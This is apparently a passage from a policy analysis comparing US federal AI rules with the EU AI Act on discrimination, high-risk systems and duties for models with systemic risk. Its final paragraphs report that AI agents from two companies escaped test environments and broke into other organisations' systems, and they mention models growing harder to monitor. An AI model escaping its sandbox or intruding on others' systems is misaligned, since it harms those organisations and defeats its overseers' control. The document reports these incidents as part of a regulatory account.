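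The totals kept rising as more reports came in, and OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 351 uses affecting rights or safety by 23 January 2025. Most of the systems in the December count never faced the full stop-use rule under M-24-10, because their extensions could run until December 2025 and the Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025.

### How far the order joined its two concerns

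Biden treated discrimination and dangerous capabilities as parts of one policy. The order's opening section mentions discrimination and risks to national security in the same sentence. Section 2 includes safety and civil rights among eight principles that agencies had to follow where appropriate. The order's definition of red-teaming covers both discriminatory outputs and misuse.

Biden also gave NIST 270 days to write a companion document on generative AI for its general framework for managing AI risks. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) records that the institute released the document on 26 July 2024, the day of the deadline. The document covers both concerns. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2024), its list of risks includes harmful bias as well as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

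A company could use the profile to check one model for both problems, but it did not have to. NIST presents the profile as a way for organisations to choose actions that suit their own goals and priorities. Friedler and Selbst note that the underlying framework does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so an organisation willing to accept high risk could follow it and do little.

Government purchasing was another connection. Young encouraged agencies to put risk requirements in their contracts for generative AI, "particularly for dual-use foundation models", which section 4.2 covered. An agency could ask the developer for red-team results on discriminatory as well as unsafe or deceptive outputs. This might have given developers a commercial reason to test for bias, since the federal government is a very large customer. But Young only recommended these requirements, and developers that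 did not sell to the government could ignore them.

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Biden issued that October to carry out another part of the order, came closer to testing for security and civil-rights risks together. It put NIST's AI Safety Institute in charge of voluntary testing of the most capable models before and after release. The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and, "as appropriate", discrimination and other risks to civil rights.

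The binding parts of the order remained separate:

| | Section 4.2 | Sections 7 and 8 | Section 10.1(b) and M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct they concerned | Model developers, owners of large computing clusters and cloud providers | Departments, with requests to independent regulators | Federal agencies, including independent regulators |
| Main legal basis | Defense Production Act and emergency powers | Existing civil-rights and sector laws | The order and the statutes of 2020 and 2022 |
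| Main test | Capability, training compute or cluster size | Unlawful discrimination and related harms in a particular field | Effect of an agency's use on rights or safety |

A system could easily meet one test and not another. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimates patients' health risks with logistic regression, a simple statistical method that needs a minute fraction of the computing power in section 4.2's thresholds. M-24-10 could still cover such a model because of its effect on patients. A developer could also train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and report on its hacking capabilities, but the order would not require the developer to check whether the model ranked job applicants by race.

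The word "safety" also had different meanings in M-24-10 and section 4.2. In M-24-10 it referred to what might happen when an agency used AI to control a dam or diagnose a patient, while in section 4.2 it concerned the model's own capabilities.

Bias in a general-purpose model can spread to many hiring or benefits tools built on it, and the model's developer may be better placed to find it than each buyer. This was a practical reason to link work on fundamental rights more closely with work on systemic risk. The order gave officials several ways to encourage developers to test for bias but no power to require it, so the link was much stronger in policy than in law.

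The separation did have a legal advantage. The rules for government AI did not depend on the Defense Production Act, so they could have stayed in force if a court had accepted Chilson's objections and struck down the reporting duty.

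## The AI Act's protections for fundamental rights

M-24-10 did not cover private employers, landlords or lenders. The AI Act covers many of them, mostly through the method the EU uses to keep unsafe toys and medical devices off the market. A manufacturer shows that its product meets common requirements, puts the CE marking on it and may then sell it in every member state. National market surveillance authorities check products on sale and can order companies to withdraw them. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) describes the Act as combining fundamental rights protection with this kind of product-safety regulation.

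### Rights protection in a market law

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a market law that also protects fundamental rights. The legislators used Article 114, the EU treaty's single-market power, to prevent conflicting national rules on AI. According to the Act's recitals (explanatory opening paragraphs), that meant setting one level of protection for the whole EU, and they chose a high one.

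This legal basis also prevents national governments from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows them. The Act lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and restrict police use of biometric identification more tightly.

Because a rule about police cameras is harder to justify as a market measure, the legislators also relied on Article 16 for three sets of rules on law enforcement. These cover remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), biometric categorisation, and assessments of the risk that someone will commit a crime.

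Meding notes that the Commission's original drafts of the AI Act contained no explicit individual rights, and that members of Parliament did not at first make algorithmic discrimination a priority. The final text brings rights into product law by broadening what counts as a hazard. Providers of high-risk systems must look for risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights", so the maker of a hiring tool must treat discrimination much as other manufacturers treat physical hazards.

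### Prohibited practices

The Act's strictest rights provisions are the bans in Article 5, most of which apply to selling a system as well as using it. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published the full text with the 2026 changes marked, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The original bans cover AI systems that:

- manipulate or deceive people into decisions that are likely to cause significant harm
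- distort people's behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation
- score people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated context
- predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
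- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation

The 2026 amendment added two bans on AI-generated sexual material.

A qualifying word limits many of the bans. A police force may not use AI to predict that a man will commit burglary based "solely" on his profile, but it may use AI to support an officer's assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban on manipulation is wider in one respect, because it covers systems with a manipulative effect even if nobody intended it.

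The last of the original bans is on live biometric identification by police in public places. It has three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Police can use an exception only if national law provides for it, and they need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

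It is uncertain whether any of these bans would have covered the Dutch childcare model. A family could have argued that officials had suspended its benefit because of an unjustified social score. But the ban on social scoring applies only to evaluation "over a certain period of time", and the Dutch model scored individual applications. The model fits much better in the Act's next category, high-risk systems, which companies may sell and authorities may use under certain conditions.

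### High-risk systems

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under other EU law, as many medical devices do. Otherwise its use must appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The annex lists specific uses within each area, including filtering job applications under employment and, under essential services, deciding who may receive public benefits, scoring credit, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance.

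The Commission can add a use to one of these eight areas if the use is at least as risky as those already listed, but it cannot add a ninth area on its own. Article 7 requires it to consider, among other things, how far people depend on the outcome, whether they can realistically opt out, and how much power the deployer has over them. These criteria are better suited to judging systems that decide on benefits than to judging household appliances.

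Not every system with a listed use is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. At least one of four conditions must apply:

| Condition | Possible example |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming forms by type |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Correcting the language of a finished report |
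| It detects departures from earlier decision patterns and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review | Alerting a school to unusual marks after a teacher has graded |
| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Translating documents for a case officer |

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. In EU data-protection law, profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work or economic situation. Software that ranks job applicants by predicted performance is profiling them, so its provider could not claim the exemption by calling the ranking "preparatory".

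The provider initially decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. A market surveillance authority can disagree and require full compliance, and the provider faces a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. M-24-10 also allowed a presumption to be rebutted, but the agency using the system made that decision.

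### Risk, data and human oversight

Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Some risk may remain if it "is judged to be acceptable". The process covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, so it largely excludes risks such as an employer's decision to ignore its own equal-opportunities policy.

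Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures to prevent or reduce them. For example, a tool trained on the past decisions of a company that rarely hired women may learn to give women's CVs low scores.

To find such a bias, a provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity or religion, which data-protection law treats as especially sensitive. Article 10(5) of the original Act allowed providers to use this information in exceptional cases if other data, including synthetic data, were not adequate. They had to secure it, keep it from other parties and delete it once they had corrected the bias. The 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other systems and to deployers.

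The Act does not define bias or specify how to measure it. This is a problem because, as Meding points out, some mathematical measures of fairness are incompatible with one another. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 50 in the first group and 30 in the second are suitable. A tool that made no errors in either group would shortlist 50 and 30, so the second group's selection rate would be much lower. To shortlist 40 from each group, the tool would have to reject ten suitable people from the first and accept ten unsuitable people from the second. This example also relies on a fair measure of suitability.

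A provider could therefore test several measures and report the one that makes its product look best, a practice Meding calls "fairness hacking". Technical standards could narrow the choice of measures, and Meding expects the standards that European bodies are developing to make these provisions easier to apply. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, so a technical committee may decide much of what non-discrimination means for a particular product.

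The Act makes both the provider and the deployer responsible for human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Dutch civil servants would have struggled to exercise this kind of oversight because they could not see the information behind a score. The Act does not generally require a person to review every decision, but for some biometric systems two people normally have to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

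Deployers have other duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and, where they control the input data, make sure it is relevant and representative. They must keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authority. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

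### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Because a provider cannot know every setting in which customers will use its product, Article 27 makes some deployers assess the effect on fundamental rights in their own setting before they first use a high-risk system. Under the original wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry out the assessment for any Annex III system except those for critical infrastructure. Other deployers must do so only if they use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that uses AI to rank job applicants is therefore not covered.

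The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, in the light of the provider's information
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will govern the system internally and handle complaints

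The deployer must update this information when it changes and send the results to the market surveillance authority. It may reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case, or rely on one by the provider. Many deployers also have to assess the risks to personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Under the original Article 27, the fundamental rights assessment was to complement the GDPR assessment, and the 2026 amendment lets deployers copy or cross-reference the relevant parts.

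Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the deployer must abandon the system, and the authority does not have to approve the assessment. A benefits agency could describe a serious risk of wrongful refusals, set up a complaints office and go ahead. It would still have to meet its other duties, and the authority could intervene later. Under M-24-10, by contrast, US agencies were not to use a system whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

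Parliament had wanted a stronger duty, which under its negotiating position of June 2023 would have covered nearly all deployers of Annex III systems, including private employers, with an exception for critical infrastructure. Deployers would have had to check that their use complied with fundamental rights law and draw up a detailed plan for reducing the harms. If they could not produce such a plan, they could not have used the system. Deployers other than small and medium-sized companies would also have had to involve, as far as possible, representatives of the people affected, such as equality bodies, and give them six weeks to respond.

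The negotiators removed private employers from the general duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. They also dropped mandatory consultation and the rule that deployers must give up a system if they have no plan to reduce its harms. Parliament had wanted that plan in place beforehand. The final text instead requires deployers to say what they will do if a risk materialises. The change matters most to people who can't wait for a remedy, such as someone who has lost a benefit and needs the money that week.

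The content of the assessment also depends on the questionnaire that deployers will have to complete. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) had already set out key elements for a model template. Mantelero's later guidance for researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), places the assessment in a tradition that includes the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It treats participation as a separate topic, although Article 27 does not require it.

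The European Commission published a draft of the official template on 16 November 2026. According to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questions follow the structure of Article 27, and an explanatory notice covers which deployers must carry out an assessment and when. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, and it plans to turn the final version into an online tool. Deployers will have to use the template from 2 December 2027, when the duty to carry out an assessment starts to apply.

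A questionnaire makes assessments easier to complete and compare, but it could also encourage deployers to fill in boxes without thinking much about the people affected. The trial with real systems may show how serious that risk is.

### Authorities, complaints and explanations

Market surveillance authorities usually deal with products, and their staff may know little about discrimination. Article 77 therefore involves the national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data-protection authorities. Under the original text, these bodies could demand any documentation the Act required a company to keep on an Annex III system, if they needed it for their work. If the documents were not enough to establish whether someone had broken the law, they could ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

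Under the 2026 amendment, a rights body now asks the market surveillance authority for documents, and the authority must give it access and, where necessary, obtain them from the provider or deployer. Companies have fewer authorities to answer to, but an equality body now depends on the market surveillance authority to act quickly. The amendment requires the authority to do so "without undue delay" and the two bodies to cooperate closely.

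When a market surveillance authority suspects that a system endangers fundamental rights, it must investigate and work with the relevant rights body. If the system breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers people's rights, the authority must require the company to remove the danger.

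Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. Complainants do not have to show personal harm, so a campaign group could complain about a benefits system. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision or compensation.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job applicant might learn that the software ranked her 140th out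 of 200 and that the employer interviewed only the top 20, but she could not use Article 86 to demand the source code or make the employer reconsider. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and other laws can restrict it.

### Hiring and benefits under the two instruments

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks CVs, and the chain interviews the top-ranked applicants. A public agency uses another system to score whether families qualify for housing benefit, and an official signs each refusal. Annex III lists both uses. Both systems evaluate personal characteristics, so neither provider could rely on the exemption in Article 6(3), even with the official's signature.

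The table shows who would owe what to whom under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, and under Biden's order together with M-24-10.

| Party | AI Act | US order and M-24-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the CV tool | Owes the authorities proof, on request, that it has managed risks and checked the data for bias; owes the employer instructions that state the tool's accuracy and known risks | No duty specific to hiring |
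| Supermarket chain | Owes applicants notice that it uses the tool and, on request, an explanation of a harmful decision; must assign a competent person to oversee the tool | No new duty; owes applicants equal treatment under older civil-rights laws |
| Developer of the benefits system | Same duties as the developer of the CV tool | No direct duty, though the agency can set terms in its contract |
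| Benefits agency | Owes claimants notice and, on request, an explanation; owes the market surveillance authority the results of an impact assessment; must register its use | If federal, answers to OMB for testing, an impact assessment, notice of refusals and appeals; if run by a state, has none of these duties |

An agency that developed the system and put it into service under its own name would be both provider and deployer, so it would have both sets of duties.

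The two instruments differ most on private hiring. Biden's order did not change the legal position of American job applicants. The EU AI Act gives applicants rights against the employer, and an authority can investigate the AI developer even if no applicant sues. However, a private employer does not have to carry out an impact assessment unless it provides a public service.

For benefits, the EU and US protections are more evenly matched, at least if the US agency is federal. Article 27 does not require the independent review, annual testing or measures against demographic disparities that M-24-10 required, although the provider's duties under Articles 9 and 10 partly overlap with those requirements. Article 86 does not provide for human review of refusals. The EU claimant still has the stronger legal position, because a binding law gives them the right to an explanation and they can complain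 to an authority outside the agency.

### Self-assessment and existing law

One criticism of the Act is that product-safety tools are poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights, since providers largely assess their own systems. Under Article 43, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas check their own compliance before sale, without an outside body. In the eighth area, biometrics, providers can choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied official standards or specifications. Makers of hiring tools or benefits systems therefore face less outside scrutiny before sale than makers of many medical devices.

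Self-assessment is common in product law, and it can work well when there is an agreed way to measure a hazard. For example, two laboratories measuring the temperature at which a battery catches fire should get the same result. Meding describes fundamental rights as neither absolute nor quantifiable, and says they must be applied case by case. Yet under Article 9, the company that wants to sell the product initially judges whether the remaining risk to those rights is acceptable, while the applicants and claimants bear that risk.

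The AI Act adds to older laws without replacing them. Its recitals state that existing rights and remedies remain fully applicable, including those under data-protection, consumer and employment law. EU directives already prohibit direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as race, and a claimant does not have to prove intent. They also prohibit indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a protected group, unless the employer has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate means. An employer could not defeat such a claim merely by showing that its software carries the CE marking. Data-protection law also gives people rights over decisions made solely by automated means.

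The legislators hoped to make these older rights more effective by requiring documents and records. A rejected applicant often cannot find out how the software treated her, let alone how it treated others, and test results and logs could provide that evidence. But the Act does not give her a general right to see them, and the authorities that obtain them must protect trade secrets. She must rely on the explanation under Article 86 or persuade an equality body to look into her case.

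An authority can also investigate a self-assessed system after it goes on sale, and the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment protects fundamental rights and whether there are enough qualified assessors (Article 43).

The criticism is therefore most convincing before a system goes on sale, when no one has yet been harmed and only the provider has examined the product closely. The reply is more convincing once someone can bring a claim, provided that the records exist. Providers do not yet have to create most of these records, because the EU has postponed the Annex III duties until December 2027. Until then, an applicant who suspects discrimination has to rely mainly on the older laws and whatever evidence she can obtain through them.

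## The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk

Articles 51 to 55 place duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a term that covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to public safety. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and the postponement of the Annex III duties did not affect them.

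### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 draft classified AI systems by their intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. That method works badly for a model that can write code, translate contracts or summarise medical records, depending on what the user asks for.

Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 included a first version of the model rules. These would have required providers of "foundation models" to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Parliament did not limit these duties to the largest models.

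In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI and leave developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies building such models, and the three governments did not want European developers to fall behind.

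The December 2023 agreement settled the dispute by creating two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must provide documentation and have a copyright policy, and only providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Parliament got binding rules, while the governments spared most companies the most expensive duties. The agreement also kept codes as a voluntary way to show compliance.

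### The definition of systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve. The risks of the Dutch childcare algorithm would not count as systemic, because the algorithm performed one task and was not a general-purpose model.

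The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", which ties the definition to the EU's single-market power. This impact can come from the models' "reach", meaning how widely people and companies use them, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, so a provider cannot wait until someone has been hurt before acting.

Under Article 3(65), the negative effects may concern public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The definition does not rank these five, so its wording alone gives mass discrimination the same weight as help with a biological weapon. The Code of Practice, however, does distinguish between kinds of risk.

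Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the series of companies between the model's developer and the people it affects. If a model tends to give lower marks to CVs with foreign-sounding names, and 300 software companies build hiring tools on it, applicants to thousands of employers could suffer from the same bias. An employer that configures its own tool badly may also discriminate, but that harm does not spread across the value chain.

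The words "specific to" in the definition of systemic risk are the main difficulty for fundamental rights. Simple systems discriminate too, so a provider could argue that bias does not arise from high-impact capabilities and that most of it falls outside the definition. However, companies trust a more capable model with more decisions, so its biases can do more harm. A bias that hardly mattered in a model nobody used for hiring could become a systemic risk if employers rely on its successor.

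Recital 110 favours the broader reading. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret a law's provisions. This one gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content. It then lists concerns from international discussions:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
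- the discovery and exploitation of software flaws
- models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- loss of human control, whether or not anyone intended it
- harmful bias and discrimination
- disinformation and harm to privacy
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity

All four topics on which Biden wanted interim test results have a counterpart in this list.

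The Commission still describes the range of systemic risks in similar terms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission, in announcing the start of enforcement, named threats to fundamental rights alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and described them all as risks of large-scale harm.

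### Classification and notification

Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if technical methods such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have such capabilities, so the Commission does not have to test it before the duties apply.

The Commission bases its own designations on criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's parameters, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

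The Scientific Panel can prompt a designation with a formal alert. The European Commission describes the panel as 60 independent experts who warn the AI Office about systemic risks and advise it on classification. The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

The classification criteria do not include whether a model discriminates. A model with modest capabilities and few users therefore stays outside the class no matter how biased it is. But once a model is classified because of its capabilities or reach, its provider must look for risks to fundamental rights that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

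Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. A provider may therefore have to notify before training is complete. The provider can submit evidence that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as a model with systemic risk.

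A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new and objective reasons. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

### The EU and US thresholds compared

By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text requires

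6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

A training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations is 3.6 times the EU threshold and 36 percent of the US one. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, was about this size. The developer of such a model would pass the EU threshold after training on about 4.2 trillion tokens and the US threshold after about 42 trillion.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU threshold | Above the US threshold |
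|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The AI Act has both the lower threshold and the heavier duties. If the developer of the model in the middle row sells it in the EU, the developer must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. The US order would not have required the developer to report that model on the basis of its training compute.

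The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU threshold by June 2025. Far fewer had passed the US threshold, and Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3 was one of them. Both numbers will have risen since, because developers have kept increasing the size of their training runs.

The rule of thumb can underestimate the computing that counts toward the EU threshold. Under Recital 111, this total includes all computing meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A model whose main training run used 9 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ after further training.

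Some capable models fall below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. The Commission's power to designate models is meant for such cases, but officials first have to notice the model and gather enough evidence.

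### Duties of model providers

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models whether or not the models pose systemic risk. They must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training and testing, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- tell companies that build systems on the model what it can and cannot do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
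- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

The information that Article 53 requires model providers to give system builders could help those builders protect rights. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, has to examine the tool for discrimination, which is easier if it knows how the underlying model performs. But Article 53 does not expressly require the model's provider to test for bias.

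Providers of free and open-source models do not have to provide the documentation or the information for system builders if they publish the model's parameters and the model does not pose systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they market a model there. Open-source providers have a similar exemption from this duty.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it fail or misbehave. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

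These duties go further than section 4.2 of Biden's order, which required reports but no action on the results. An EU provider that finds that its model can help someone make a biological weapon must reduce the risk. But the provider does not need a licence or the Commission's approval before release. It makes the first judgement about which risks are serious and which safeguards are enough, much as the maker of a hiring tool does under Article 9.

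Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to an August 2026 client alert from the law firm WSGR. A company may therefore owe the duties for its newest model but not yet for an older one it still sells.

### Where the Act mentions both concerns

Providers of models with systemic risk must deal with fundamental rights mainly because of how Article 3 defines "systemic risk" and "serious incident". A serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights. If an AI agent broke into a company's network and copied personal data, the provider might therefore have to report the incident as a breach of data-protection law as well as a security failure.

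The operative articles seldom connect the two. A table in Meding's paper lists 42 articles of the Act that use terms related to fairness or refer to them through a definition:

| Terms in the article | Number of articles | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | 12 | 3, 51 to 56, 68, 90, 92, 93 and 101 |
| Fundamental rights | 25 | 1 to 3, 6, 7, 9, 10, 13, 14, 27, 28, 36, 40, 41, 43, 57, 58, 66, 67, 70, 77, 79, 82, 86 and 112 |
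| Both | 1 | 3 |

Meding's list omits Article 5, which requires police to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before using live biometric identification. Article 5 does not mention systemic risk, so adding it would leave Article 3 as the only overlap.

Article 55 covers fundamental rights without repeating the term, because its duties to assess systemic risks rely on the definition of systemic risk, which includes them. A word count therefore does not measure how much protection each article gives. Even so, Articles 53 to 55 contain no instruction to test for discrimination and no right for people harmed by a biased model. Meding concludes that the Act regulates discrimination by general-purpose models only implicitly and places most of its non-discrimination provisions in the rules on high-risk systems.

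National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission, through the AI Office, enforces the duties for models with systemic risk. Article 77 gives equality bodies and other rights authorities access to documents, but not to a developer's systemic-risk assessment.

### Powers to investigate and fine

Until its powers under the AI Act began in August 2026, the Commission relied on companies' cooperation. That spring, OpenAI offered it access to a new model, but Anthropic had not given EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would obtain access to Mythos if necessary once it had those powers, IAPP reported.

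*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the Commission can use in sequence. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Article 93 lets it require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk, and ultimately to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

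The Commission can hold talks with a provider before it requires any measures. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations in the same way.

Detailed rules on access took effect on 10 August. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials can demand access to source code, model weights and the computers that host the model. They can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while they interact with it. A provider may have to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, since it could use that information to prepare the model for the tests.

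The same rules allow interim measures in urgent cases. If officials make a preliminary finding that a provider has broken the Act, and there is a risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep the model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. But before it imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The 3 percent limit is less than half the 7 percent limit for prohibited practices such as social scoring. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

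### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

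Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU. Many of the questions were about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had also received questions on safety and security (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission wanted to know how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored a model's use after release.

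None of the topics Virkkunen named is specifically about discrimination, though questions about outside evaluation or monitoring could cover it, and the Commission may have asked more than she disclosed. The first public use of the powers concentrated on security and copyright, even though the definition of systemic risk also allows the Commission to ask about fundamental rights.

According to Euractiv, a company that ignores such a request does not immediately face a fine, but the Commission can send a further request and fine the company if it fails to answer that one. The AI Office also continues to use less formal methods. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient.

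The Commission then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

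According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

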